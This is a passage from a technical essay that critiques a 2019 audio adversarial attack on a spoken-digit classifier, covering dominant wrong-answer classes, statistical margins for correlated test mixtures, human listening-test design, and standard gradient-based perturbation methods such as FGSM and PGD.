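Their proposed explanation is that, during training, the weights of each layer adapt to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds, then determine the output. If a digit classifier's biases slightly favour "seven", it will answer "seven" in most near-ties.

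This fits the noise test fairly well but the overlay test less well. The wrong answers on overlays had a mean confidence of 57.5%, and the wrong "nines" 68%, both far above 10%. "Eight" was also a common answer under noise, but the "six" became "eight" only once in the overlay test. Kang and colleagues tested images and text, not sound, and found exceptions, including inputs designed to mislead the network. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested, which had a mean confidence of 91% on pure noise, seems to be another. A tester can look for a fallback digit directly by giving the classifier white noise, silence and unrelated sounds, with no base digit, and counting how often it gives each digit.

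### Dominant classes in speech commands

*Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, by Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, is the most detailed study of favoured wrong answers in this field. They used a search to build universal perturbations, which are single signals that cause errors when added to many recordings. Their network used MFCCs and had 12 classes: ten command words from Speech Commands plus "unknown" and "silence". It classified 85.5% of the clean test recordings correctly.

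The researchers built ten universal perturbations without specifying which wrong answers to aim for. On average, the perturbations changed the answer for 38% of the correctly classified test recordings. For nine of the ten, most of the changed answers were "left" or "unknown", and for the other, the most common wrong answer was "up". When the researchers repeated the experiment with "left" excluded as a target, "unknown" became the most common wrong answer for nine of the ten new perturbations. When they excluded both "left" and "unknown", the most common wrong answer was "up" for seven perturbations, "right" for two and "go" for one. Each time, one class still accounted for most of the errors, but the share of changed answers fell to 35% and then 34%. The network was apparently easier to push towards some classes than others.

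An older suggestion was that the favoured classes take up more of the space of possible recordings. Vadillo and colleagues classified a million random inputs and got "silence" every time, which was never a favoured class. This is weaker evidence against the suggestion than a million varied inputs would be, because drawing 16,000 samples independently at random always produces loud white noise, so the inputs all sounded much the same. The "silence" class in Speech Commands also consists of background noise.

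Vadillo and colleagues conclude that a class becomes dominant when the network is especially sensitive to the patterns it associates with that class. The network classified the perturbation as the favoured class with high confidence even without a recording underneath. They then reversed the procedure and made 100 quiet signals for each of the 12 classes, designed only to make the network confidently assign the signal to that class. When added to recordings, these signals also caused errors, and between 83% and 96% of the errors went to the intended class. Some classes worked much better than others. Signals for "left" changed 33% of the answers and signals for "unknown" 30%, while signals for "yes" changed only 17%.

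The other part concerns the boundaries between classes. For many recordings, the researchers calculated a small change just large enough to alter the answer, then looked for directions these changes shared. With MFCCs, the 50 most important shared directions each altered 56% of the answers on average, compared with 19% for directions derived in the same way from random noise. The network was therefore vulnerable to much the same changes across many different recordings. Most of the shared directions led to "left" or "unknown".

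That "seven" and "nine" were the dominant classes of the 2019 network is only a hypothesis at present. Vadillo and colleagues call a class dominant if it attracts at least a third of the recordings that belong to other classes, but "seven" and "nine" each attracted 41 of the 405 mixtures with another base digit, or 10%. Vadillo and colleagues' perturbations also came from a search, unlike the overlays and white noise of 2019. Even in their network, directions derived from random noise led to "left" and "unknown" much less consistently than those derived from the search.

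An overlaid digit has something in common with the signals made for a single class, because the network had classified each of the ten files with nearly full confidence. If the result for those signals also held for overlaid digits, the wrong answer should usually have been the overlaid digit. For the base recordings of "six" and "three", it was in at most 36 of the 50 errors. A tester could test the hypothesis properly by making quiet signals for each of the ten digits and checking whether the signals for "seven" and "nine" cause the most errors in a rebuilt network.

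### How much 450 mixtures can show

If the 450 mixtures were independent trials, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of error of

1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ) = 1.96 · √( 0.738 × 0.262 / 450 ),

or about 4 points, so the accuracy would lie between roughly 70% and 78%. But they aren't independent. Each base recording appears in 45 mixtures, and a recording that fails with one overlay, like the "six", is more likely to fail with another. Five mixtures of the same pair at different levels are even more alike, since an overlay that causes an error at 20% will usually do so at 50% too.

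A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of mixtures per base recording and ρ is the correlation between errors in two mixtures of the same recording. The correlation is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if all 45 mixtures of a recording are always right or wrong together. If ρ were 0.2, for example, the factor would be 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8. The margin would grow to about 13 points, and the range would become 61% to 86%. The 450 mixtures would contain about as much information as 46 independent ones.

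A ρ of 0.2 seems reasonable given the published counts. "Six" had 33 errors and "three" had 17, which leaves 68 for the other eight recordings. If those 68 were spread as evenly as possible, the estimate of ρ would be about 0.14 and the margin 11 points. A less even spread would make both larger.

Because the test had only one recording of each digit, we can't tell how much of the difference between "six" and the others comes from the word and how much from the particular recording, which would change with a new choice of files. Any (part) due to the word would reappear with every recording of it, and isn't sampling error, because the test included all ten digits. The 13 points may therefore be somewhat too wide for the overall accuracy. A claim about a particular digit, such as the weakness of "six", rests on a single recording.

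The table gives the margin for other designs at the same accuracy and ρ = 0.2.

| Base recordings | Mixtures of each | Total mixtures | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 | ±12.7 points |
| 10 | 450 | 4,500 | ±12.2 points |
| 90 | 5 | 450 | ±5.5 points |
| 450 | 1 | 450 | ±4.1 points |

Making ten times as many mixtures from the same ten recordings would have barely reduced the margin of error. Using nine recordings of each digit, with five mixtures per recording, would have cut it by more than half without any extra classifications.

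The noise test has the same problem. Its 5,000 recordings come from ten speakers, with 500 recordings each. The margin of error would be 1.2 points if the recordings were independent, but with groups this large, even a correlation of 0.05 within speakers raises it to about 6 points. The difference between 75.04% under noise and 73.8% with overlays is therefore far too small to interpret.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how inaccurate the simple calculation can be. They simulated the errors of two speech recognisers on 3,000 utterances, in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.2 within each block, and calculated a 95% interval for the difference in error rate. Over 1,000 repetitions, the simple calculation, which ignores the blocks, gave intervals that contained the true difference only 54.4% of the time, compared with 94.7%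 for intervals that took the blocks into account. On real recordings of meetings, with each speaker in each meeting as a block, taking the blocks into account more than doubled the standard error, from 0.067 to 0.153 points.

The blockwise bootstrap needs no estimate of ρ. For a noise test with speakers as the blocks, the program draws as many speakers as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so one speaker may appear twice and another not at all. It takes all the recordings of each speaker drawn, calculates the accuracy, and repeats the procedure about 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples speakers this way and describes it as standard practice. To get an interval for the drop in accuracy, the program should calculate clean and noisy accuracy from the same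 draw each time and subtract the noisy accuracy from the clean.

Overlay tests need a further step because every mixture combines two recordings. A loud or unusually clear "seven" affects all the mixtures that contain it, whatever the base digit. The program can draw the speakers of the base digits and those of the overlaid digits separately, and then draw recordings within each speaker. Each mixture is counted as many times as its base recording was drawn multiplied by the number of times its overlaid recording was drawn, so two draws of one and three of the other give a count of six. The same procedure gives intervals for the share of errors above 75% confidence and the share in which the classifier answered "seven". Both figures are less certain than overall accuracy because they rest on only 118 errors, about 33 of them from one file.

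Resampling works poorly with very few speakers. Liu and Peng's simulation with blocks of 30 had 100 blocks, and their proof assumes that the number of blocks keeps growing. With only ten speakers, the interval can be too narrow. With AudioMNIST, a tester can rotate the speakers as Becker and colleagues did, so that each of the sixty serves as a test speaker once.

Rotation requires training several networks, so it evaluates a method of building systems, which Ferrer and colleagues distinguish from evaluating one finished system. If a company wants to know how well the classifier in its product works in noise, it should resample the test speakers without retraining the classifier. To support a claim about convolutional networks with MFCCs in general, the tester has to retrain with different random seeds, resample the test speakers for each trained network, and pool all the results into one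 interval. Redden and colleagues trained their network once, so even a correctly calculated interval would describe only that network.

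## Finding out what people hear

Redden and colleagues call their overlay attack "virtually undetectable" and conclude that they have shown the overlays are "difficult for humans to detect". They report no listening test for either the overlays or the noisy files.

"Detect" can also mean several things. Suppose somebody hears "six" with a quiet "seven" underneath. A tester can ask four questions:

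1. Does the listener notice anything unusual?
2. Does the listener notice a second voice?
3. Does the listener still name the base digit, "six"?
4. Can the listener name the overlaid digit, "seven"?

An attack goes unnoticed only if the answer to question 1 is no. Question 3 matters because if people no longer hear "six", it is hard to count the classifier's failure to recognize it as an error.

The answers often differ for the same recording. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, describe two earlier studies in which researchers hid voice commands in songs. Almost none of the listeners heard speech, but a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise. (Vadillo and Santana also worked on the study of dominant classes.)

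The wording of the question matters too, because someone who can't transcribe a clip may still be able to tell that it contains speech. In an experiment from *Can you hear me now?* (2020), 83 people judged whether a sound was adversarial speech or a closely matched sound with no speech in it. They were right 62.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and nine in ten did better than chance.

### Digits in noise

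Hearing clinics have a standard test that answers question 3 for noise, called the digits-in-noise test or digit triplet test. A listener hears three digits, such as "two, five, one", in steady noise and types them on a keypad. *Evaluating a smartphone digits-in-noise test as part of the audiometric test battery* (Potgieter, Swanepoel and Smits, 2018) evaluates a version in which the SNR falls by 2 dB after a correct answer and rises by 2 dB after a wrong one. The SNR soon stays close to the level at which the listener is right half the time. The average SNR of the triplets is the listener's speech reception threshold, and a lower threshold means better hearing in noise. A list of 27 triplets takes about three minutes, according to *The Oldenburg Hearing Health Record (OHHR)*, a database of hearing tests.

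The noise is usually speech-shaped. Masalski, Adamczyk and Morawski (2021), in *Optimization of the Speech Test Material*, made theirs by filtering white noise. Rosendahl, Tronstad and Øygarden (2025), in *Development and evaluation of the Digit Triplet Test in Swahili language*, overlaid recordings of the digits 10,000 times with random delays, until no word stood out.

The table gives mean thresholds for listeners with normal hearing in this kind of noise. Rosendahl and colleagues measured the Swahili thresholds with 23 native speakers and collected the French, German and Finnish ones from other studies. The American English figure comes from earlier work by Dimitrijevic, Smith and colleagues, as reported in their 2019 paper *Neural indices of listening effort in noisy environments*.

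| Language | What counts as correct | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | each digit separately | −10.3 dB |
| Swahili | all three digits | −8.9 dB |
| French | all three digits | −6.4 dB |
| German | all three digits | −9.3 dB |
| Finnish | all three digits | −10.8 dB |
| American English | all three digits | −16.4 dB |

At all these thresholds the noise is much stronger than the speech. The thresholds differ by 10 dB between versions of the test, so a result is hard to interpret without the norm for the same recordings. Dimitrijevic and colleagues tested cochlear implant users and found a mean threshold of −7.7 dB. This is almost 9 dB worse than the norm for their test, but it would look normal on the French version.

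The scoring rule accounts for the difference between the two Swahili thresholds. If a listener gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, all three are right with probability p³. For p³ to be 50%, p has to be 79%, which takes a slightly higher SNR. Rosendahl and colleagues describe the chance of getting a digit right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4s(T − L))),

where L is the SNR, T is the threshold and s is the slope of the curve at the threshold. For single digits they found a T of −10.3 dB and an s of 0.217 per dB. By this formula p reaches 79% about 1.5 dB above T, close to the measured gap of 1.4 dB.

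An average listener's accuracy on single digits falls steeply, from 99% at an SNR of −5 dB to 50% at −10.3 dB and 9% at −13 dB. This makes the 2019 white-noise test more puzzling. Networks similar to the one in that study fell to 75% accuracy at an SNR of about 13 dB, where a person with normal hearing would understand practically every digit. Yet Redden and colleagues found most of their noisy files difficult to understand. If they were right, the noise was probably stronger than the speech, and their network was far more robust to it than similar ones. If the SNR was around 13 dB, the files were unpleasant to hear but intelligible. The norms are for speech-shaped noise, so they can't settle the question for white noise, but a short listening test with the original files could.

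### Digits among other voices

For overlaid digits, the closest measurement on people comes from Parthasarathy, Hancock and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up and top-down neural signatures of disordered multi-talker speech perception*. They tested 23 young and middle-aged adults with normal hearing on the usual clinical test. The listeners first got to know a man's voice. They then heard him say four digits while another man and a woman each said four different digits at the same moments. The listeners typed the first man's digits, and an answer was correct only if all four were right.

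The listeners got 70.7% of the four-digit strings right at a mean SNR of 2.4 dB, which corresponds to about 92% of single digits if errors are independent. Individual thresholds ranged from 0 to 7 dB. Four people had thresholds below 0 dB, the lowest level in the test, and the researchers recorded them as 0, so the true mean is a little lower than 2.4 dB.

If the ten recordings in the 2019 study were equally loud, its overlays had SNRs of about 6 to 20 dB. All but the loudest overlays therefore had SNRs above the threshold of even the worst listener in the 2020 study. Listeners in that study had to follow four digits against two other people, while the overlay test has only one digit and one competing voice.

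Adding a second competing talker makes speech much harder to understand. Thomas and colleagues asked ten people to pick out a number and a colour from a sentence spoken by a man. The threshold for getting half right was −18.1 dB with one competing woman and, judging by the published averages, about −10 dB with one competing man. It was −2.0 dB with two competing men, and not significantly different with one man and one woman. So removing one of the two competitors in the 2020 task would probably lower the thresholds by several decibels.

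Two differences work the other way. Parthasarathy and colleagues' listeners knew whose voice to follow, but someone hearing an overlay for the first time has only loudness to go by. That should be enough at 10 dB, but not if the overlaid file was loud enough to make the two digits equally strong. The 2020 study also left out "seven", one of the two digits that matter most in the 2019 results, because it has two syllables. Still, if the files were about equally loud before mixing, people with normal hearing would very probably name the base digit in nearly all of the 450 mixtures.

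The thresholds from Thomas and colleagues also help with question 4 because they show how quiet a voice can be before people can no longer make out its words. When the overlaid digit is the target, the base digit is the competing sound and the SNR is negative.

| Overlay amplitude | Level of the overlaid digit relative to the base digit | Compared with the threshold for a voice of the other sex (−18 dB) | Compared with the threshold for a voice of the same sex (−10 dB) |
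|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20.0 dB | just below | well below |
| 20% | −14.0 dB | above | below |
| 30% | −10.5 dB | above | about equal |
| 40% | −8.0 dB | above | above |
| 50% | −6.0 dB | above | above |

An attentive listener could therefore probably name many of the overlaid digits, and noticing a second voice should be easier than naming the word, so it is hard to believe that most of the overlays are "virtually undetectable". The comparison is rough. Thomas and colleagues' listeners knew they had to follow the sentence that began with the name "John", while an unsuspecting person wouldn't be trying to follow the quieter voice. But they also had to get two words right instead of a single digit.

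Brungart (2001), in *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, measured how well people understood one phrase while a second voice spoke another. Below 0 dB, where the target voice was the quieter one, intelligibility generally levelled off, and in some cases it improved as the target became quieter still, probably because a difference in loudness helps people tell the two voices apart. Listeners did worst when the same person spoke both phrases. To find out how well overlaid speech can go unnoticed, a tester should therefore include some pairs in which one speaker says both digits.

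Ihlefeld and Shinn-Cunningham (2008), in *Spatial release from energetic and informational masking*, asked questions 3 and 4 together. Four listeners heard two people speak at once and reported the colour and number from both sentences. The second talker was between 0 and 40 dB quieter than the first. When both voices came from the same direction and the second was 40 dB quieter, listeners got all four words right about 6% of the time, which is what they would score by hearing the louder talker and guessing the rest. The score rose to about 70% as the levels became more equal, and most errors were failures to report the quieter talker. The experimenters had reduced each voice to eight narrow frequency bands that the other voice didn't use, so the voices masked each other less than ordinary speech would. The percentages won't apply to overlaid digits, but listeners will probably still lose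 the quieter talker's words first.

### Understanding the word and hearing the change

People can understand a word perfectly and still hear that something is wrong with the recording. At an SNR of −5 dB, the noise has three times the power of the speech and is obvious, yet an average listener gets 99% of digits right. A high score on question 3 is therefore no evidence about question 1.

Researchers who study attacks have sometimes treated the two as the same. An early example is *SirenAttack*, in which Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) searched for small perturbations that made a speech-command classifier output a word of their choice. They recruited 200 native English speakers online, and each listened to 20 clean and 20 altered commands. The listeners recognised 93.5% of the clean commands and 92% of the altered ones, and nobody heard an altered command as the target word. Du and colleagues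 concluded that the changes have little effect on human perception and that the attack is stealthy.

But they also asked whether anything sounded abnormal. For the altered recordings, 38.5% of participants answered "a little noisy" and 10.5% answered "noisy", so about half noticed something. Few of them blamed the recording. Most apparently blamed their loudspeaker or something else, which may be enough for an attacker. The study doesn't report these figures for the clean commands, and some people would have called those noisy too. The perturbations for this classifier had an average SNR of about 22 dB, slightly quieter than the 10% overlays of 2019 if those files were equally loud.

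Vadillo and Santana separated the questions more carefully. They built universal perturbations, each for recordings of one word, to attack a speech-command classifier that used MFCCs. Their 18 listeners took two tests. In the first, each person heard 12 recordings, about half of which were altered. For each recording, they named the command and rated how natural it sounded, from 1 (clearly disturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly free of one).

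The second was an ABX test. A listener hears a clean recording and its altered copy as A and B, in either order, then hears one of them again as X and has to say which it is. Anybody who can't hear the difference will be right half the time. Each person did six trials.

Every listener heard recordings of only one loudness level, so there were six people and 36 ABX trials per level.

| Loudness of the original recording | Correct in the ABX test | 95% interval |
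|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

The listeners named 94% of the commands correctly. Only four of the 13 mistakes were on altered recordings, so the perturbations didn't make the commands harder to understand. But most people could hear the perturbations in quiet and medium-volume recordings. In the quiet ones, listeners rated 86.9% of the altered recordings 1 or 2 for naturalness, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. The loud recordings largely masked the perturbation, and listeners rated the altered versions 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones.

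Vadillo and Santana conclude that people can't distinguish the altered loud recordings from the clean ones. That is more than 36 trials can show. If a listener truly hears the difference in a share d of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

c = d + (1 − d)/2,

so d = 2c − 1. The top of the interval, 72%, corresponds to hearing the difference in 44% of trials. The result is compatible with a perturbation that nobody can hear, but also with one that people notice almost half the time.

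### Why a limit on peak level isn't enough

By the usual standard, these perturbations should have passed as quiet. Earlier work on attacks against speech recognition compared the largest sample of the perturbation v with the largest sample of the recording x:

D = 20 · log₁₀( max|v| / max|x| ).

A perturbation counted as acceptable if D was below −32 dB, which means its peak was at most 2.5% of the recording's peak. Vadillo and Santana's perturbations averaged between −40 and −48 dB for the ten command words, and at least about 90% of recordings met the limit. Many of the recordings that missed it may have been among the quiet ones in the listening test, but people did almost as well with the medium ones.

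A weakness of D is that it depends on only one sample from each sound, the peak. The peak of a recording is normally in a vowel, whereas the perturbation runs through the whole file, including the near silence before and after the word. Suppose a recording of "six" has a peak of 20,000, and its samples have an average size of 3,000 during the word and 300 in the background. A perturbation with a peak of 200 and an average size of 60 gives a D of −40 dB, which is well within the limit. By average size, the perturbation is 34 dB below the speech but only 14 dB below the background noise. A listener will hear it as a hiss or buzz before and after the word.

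Vadillo and Santana therefore measured the perturbation separately in the vocal part and the background of each recording. They defined the vocal part as the continuous stretch that contains 95% of the recording's energy, and the background as the rest. In the vocal part, nearly all their perturbations were well below −32 dB. In the background, the perturbation's average level exceeded −32 dB for the great majority of recordings, and in about half of them it exceeded −20 dB.

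Other size limits have the same weakness. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) caps the change to any single sample, and acknowledges that successful audio perturbations found under such limits are often audible.

The 2019 overlays are well above the customary limit. If the two files have equal peaks, a 10% overlay has a D of −20 dB and a 50% overlay has one of −6 dB. For a 10% overlay to reach −32 dB, the overlaid file would need a peak only a quarter as high as the base file's. AudioMNIST also has very little background noise to cover a second voice, so any part of the "seven" that starts before the "six" or continues after it will be heard on its own.

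### A listening test for overlaid digits

A tester can answer the four questions with four short tasks.

| Question | Task | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Anything unusual? | ABX trial with the clean recording and the mixture | 50% |
| A second voice? | Say which of two recordings has a second voice; the other has speech-shaped noise at the same SNR | 50% |
| Base digit? | Name the digit, out of ten | 10% |
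| Overlaid digit? | Name the quieter digit, out of the nine that remain | 11% |

Tasks that mention a second voice should come last, because listeners can't forget having been told about it. The test should start by asking for the base digit, followed by an open question such as "Did you notice anything about this recording?", since this is closest to the situation of an unsuspecting person. The ABX trials should come next. They make the overlay easiest to detect, because listeners can compare it directly with the clean recording. If people fail even there, they will hardly notice it in ordinary use.

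Adding a sound makes the file louder, and listeners may respond to the loudness instead of the voice. A 50% overlay raises the power by about 1 dB, and a 10% overlay by only 0.04 dB. The tester can scale each of the listeners' copies back to the power of its clean recording, as Thomas and colleagues did before playing their sentences. The classifier's copies should stay unscaled, because rescaling them would disturb the test.

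**Headphones and room.** All listeners should use the same model of headphones, at the same volume, in a quiet room. Cheap loudspeakers and telephone lines lose high frequencies, which matters for digits with an [s]. Rosendahl and colleagues mention a French test in which the threshold for "six" shifted relative to the other digits when people listened over a telephone line, because most of the energy in that word is above 3,000 Hz. For tests at home, Parthasarathy and colleagues lent people tablets and calibrated headphones, and the software stopped the test if the room was louder than 60 decibels.

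The people who made the mixtures shouldn't serve as listeners. Neither the listener nor anyone else in the room should know which recording is altered, so a program has to randomize the order and the file names must not identify the altered recording. A standard hearing check doesn't ensure that listeners are comparable. In the 2020 study, thresholds varied by 7 dB among people who had passed one, so a digits-in-noise test is a useful addition. With a cut-off close to −9.5 dB, the South African smartphone test that Potgieter and colleagues evaluated identified 88% of people with hearing loss and passed 88% of those without.

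Each listener should hear a given base recording only once in the naming tasks, so that memory doesn't help them. The tester should use several recordings of each digit, because some are much easier to hear than others. To make the Swahili digits equally intelligible, Rosendahl and colleagues had to change the level of one recording by 11.2 dB. The naming trials also need to include the clean recordings, because people make mistakes on those too.

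**Levels.** The test can start with the five overlay levels of 2019 but should continue to quieter ones, such as 30 and 40 dB, until people can no longer hear the overlay. An adaptive procedure finds that point faster. The listener hears two recordings, one clean and one with an overlay, and says which has the overlay. The program makes the overlay quieter after two correct answers in a row and louder after each mistake. The overlay level settles where the listener answers correctly 70.7% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then 0.707², or about 50%. Parthasarathy and colleagues used this rule to measure the smallest wobble in a tone's pitch that their listeners could hear.

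Suppose a listener gets 16 of 20 ABX trials right. Under pure guessing, each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of right and wrong answers is equally likely. The number of sequences with at least 16 right answers is

4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196,

where the terms count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The probability is 6,196 / 1,048,576, or about 0.6%, so this listener almost certainly heard a difference. With 15 right it would be 2.1%, and with 14 it would be 5.8%. If 20 people each take the test, there is an 11% chance that at least one of them gets 16 or more by luck, so the tester has to look at the whole group and not pick out the best score.

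A low score is harder to interpret. Someone who hears the overlay in 40% of the trials and guesses in the rest will get 70% right on average, and will reach 15 out of 20 less than half the time. To claim that an overlay is inaudible, a tester therefore needs many more trials and an upper limit on how often people could be hearing it. If a listener gets 50 out of 100 right, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers runs from 40% to 60%, so the listener could still be hearing the overlay in one trial out of five.

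## Searching for the most harmful perturbation of a given size

A tester chooses white noise or an overlaid digit without looking inside the classifier. An attacker can do more harm by using the classifier to work out which added sound will mislead it. A short calculation shows roughly how much more harm this worst-case perturbation can do than noise of the same power.

### Why aim matters so much

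Suppose a simple classifier tells "six" from "seven" by multiplying each of a recording's 16,000 samples by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results. A total above zero means "six", and any other total means "seven". Somebody who knows the weights can lower each sample with weight +1 by one unit and raise each sample with weight −1 by one unit. Each change lowers the total by 1, so the total falls by 16,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half of them raise the total, and they typically move it by only about √16,000, or 126. Random noise would have to be about 126 times larger to move the total as far, a difference of 42 dB.

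Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the result for any classifier with flat boundaries between its classes, so the weights don't have to be equal. The length of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. If the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has length r, a perturbation in a random direction needs a length of about √d · r to change it, where d is the number of samples. For one second of sound, √d is about 89 (39 dB) at 8,000 samples per second and 219 (47 dB) at 48,000.

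They also covered the ground between random and fully aimed perturbations. Suppose an attacker gets m random directions and may search for the best combination of them. The required length is then about

√(d/m) · r.

With 160 directions out of 16,000, the factor falls from 126 to 10, so controlling 1% of the directions closes more than half of the 42 dB gap. As a demonstration, Fawzi and his co-authors built a perturbation for a photograph only from shifted and resized copies of the printed words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and searched for the intensity of each copy. Adding the perturbation changed the classifier's answer to "pineapple", although the picture looked the same. An audio version would mix in many faint recorded digits and search for the loudness of each.

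### Where the calculation breaks down

Real networks have curved boundaries, and random noise has to be so large to reach them that even a slight curve matters. For a single random direction and 16,000 samples, the proof requires a boundary so flat that the largest sphere fitting against it has a radius at least 80,000 times the distance from the recording to the boundary. The ratio may still hold for boundaries that curve more than that. In tests on four combinations of image network and data set, Fawzi and colleagues found that the required lengths were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Those tests let the search use at least 1% of all directions, which makes the flatness condition much easier to meet than it is for a single random direction.

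The factor also depends on the type of noise. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived it for noise with more power in some directions than in others. If a classifier responds only to frequencies in the lower half of the spectrum, and all the noise power is in that half, the factor for 16,000 samples falls from 126 to 89. An overlaid "seven" is even less like random noise, because the network has learned to respond to such patterns.

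The calculation also assumes that noise is as likely to push a recording away from the decision boundary as towards it, which is true of a flat boundary. Speech classifiers break this assumption because almost any white noise raises the quiet frequency bands, where the logarithm magnifies the change. In the near silence of the [k] in "six", different bursts of noise have much the same effect, so they don't cancel out. This makes random noise more harmful than the calculation predicts. But a search can also easily exploit the quiet bands, so only a measurement can show how large the gap between random noise and the most harmful perturbation is for a given digit classifier.

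### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that noise tests and worst-case tests measure two sides of the same weakness. If the boundary is flat, the share μ of noises that cause an error on a recording determines the distance to its nearest error:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

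Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each sample, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33.

The recording of "six" has a root-mean-square value of 1,500, so adding white noise at an SNR of 20 dB gives a σ of 150. If one noise in a hundred causes an error, the nearest error is at a distance of 2.33 × 150, or about 349. The noises have a length of about 19,000, which is 54 times that distance. Spread evenly over the recording, a perturbation of length 349 changes each sample by less than three units on a scale that runs to 32,767.

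| Share of noises at 20 dB that cause an error | SNR of the nearest error, if the boundary is flat |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 dB |
| 1% | 55 dB |
| 10% | 60 dB |
| 25% | 65 dB |

Under this assumption, even a classifier with an error rate of only 0.1% in mild noise will make an error on some perturbation 32 dB quieter than the noise. Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noise samples caused an error, then searched for the smallest perturbation that caused one. For most pictures, this perturbation was close to the predicted size. The main exception was a network trained on worst-case perturbations, which had errors further away than predicted.

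They also give a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). This limits how robust any classifier with that error rate can be on the noisy copies, but it doesn't determine how far the clean recording is from an error.

The 25% error rate from the 2019 noise test is the wrong input for the formula, which requires the error rate over many noises added to the same recording. Redden and his co-authors added only one noise to each recording, so a quarter of their recordings might fail under every noise and the rest under none. A tester could repeat Ford and colleagues' experiment on digits by adding 1,000 noises to each recording at each of ten levels. At a millisecond per classification, that takes ten seconds per recording.

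### Following the gradient

Trying random noises is a very poor way to find the nearest error. In the example with equal weights, the best of a thousand random perturbations moves the total about three times as far as a typical one, while the aimed perturbation moves it 126 times as far.

Most searches use the gradient. During training, a loss L measures how wrong the classifier is. It is usually −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct digit. The gradient of L with respect to the weights shows how to adjust them to reduce the loss. The same calculation can produce the gradient with respect to the 16,000 audio samples, which shows whether raising each one would increase or reduce the loss.

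The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once. It changes every sample by the same amount ε, upwards if that increases the loss and downwards if it doesn't:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) ).

For the simple classifier with known weights, this is the best possible perturbation that changes no sample by more than ε. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

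δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x + δ, y) ) ).

The clip function sets any sample of δ below −ε to −ε and any sample above ε to ε. To make the classifier output a particular wrong digit, the attacker changes the samples to reduce the loss for that digit.

Researchers usually report ε as a fraction of full scale, which makes it hard to compare with an SNR. The table converts some common values to SNRs for a recording with a root-mean-square value of 1,500, assuming every sample changes by the full ε. PGD perturbations can be somewhat quieter.

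| ε | Change in 16-bit units | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 | 33 dB |
| 0.005 | 164 | 19 dB |
| 0.01 | 328 | 13 dB |
| 0.05 | 1,638 | −1 dB |
| 0.1 | 3,277 | −7 dB |

In *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues attacked three networks trained on Speech Commands, one that takes raw samples as input and two that take log-mel bands. With an ε of 0.1, FGSM caused errors on 80% to 88% of recordings, and PGD with 20 steps caused errors on all of them. These figures are less alarming because, according to the table, the perturbation would be far louder than a word of ordinary level. White noise at 0 dB caused 73% errors in Wang and Nishizaki's MFCC network and 88% in their network with raw samples, so random noise with an ε of 0.1 might have done nearly as well as FGSM, and the experiment should have tested it.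 Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues also found that perturbations built for one network cause errors in the others, at rates between 65% and 99% for PGD, but the same doubt applies to this result.

They also tested values of ε from 0.001 to 0.05, the smallest of which they describe as virtually inaudible. Errors rose steeply as ε increased. Storing the network's numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, which saves memory on small devices, made the network more vulnerable.

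Korenev, Belokrylov and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on the neural network and defense methods*, reduced an AudioMNIST classifier's accuracy from 99% to 17% with FGSM and to zero with PGD, both with an ε of 0.95. Their ε limits the change to each value in the mel spectrogram, not to each audio sample. If those values are in decibels, as one of their settings suggests, no value changed by as much as 1 dB. This limit can't be converted into an SNR, and there may be no sound that produces the altered spectrogram, because neighbouring slices overlap and must be consistent in the samples they share. They also don't mention keeping the test speakers out of training, so the 99% may partly reflect testing on speakers the classifier had already heard.

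Some search methods find much more harmful perturbations than others. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) compares several methods on a network that correctly classifies 98.37% of clean Speech Commands recordings.

| Method | Recordings with a changed answer | Recordings changed to a chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| PGD | 45.7% | 12.6% |
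| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| The new method, based on a network that compresses audio | 96.6% | 77.7% |

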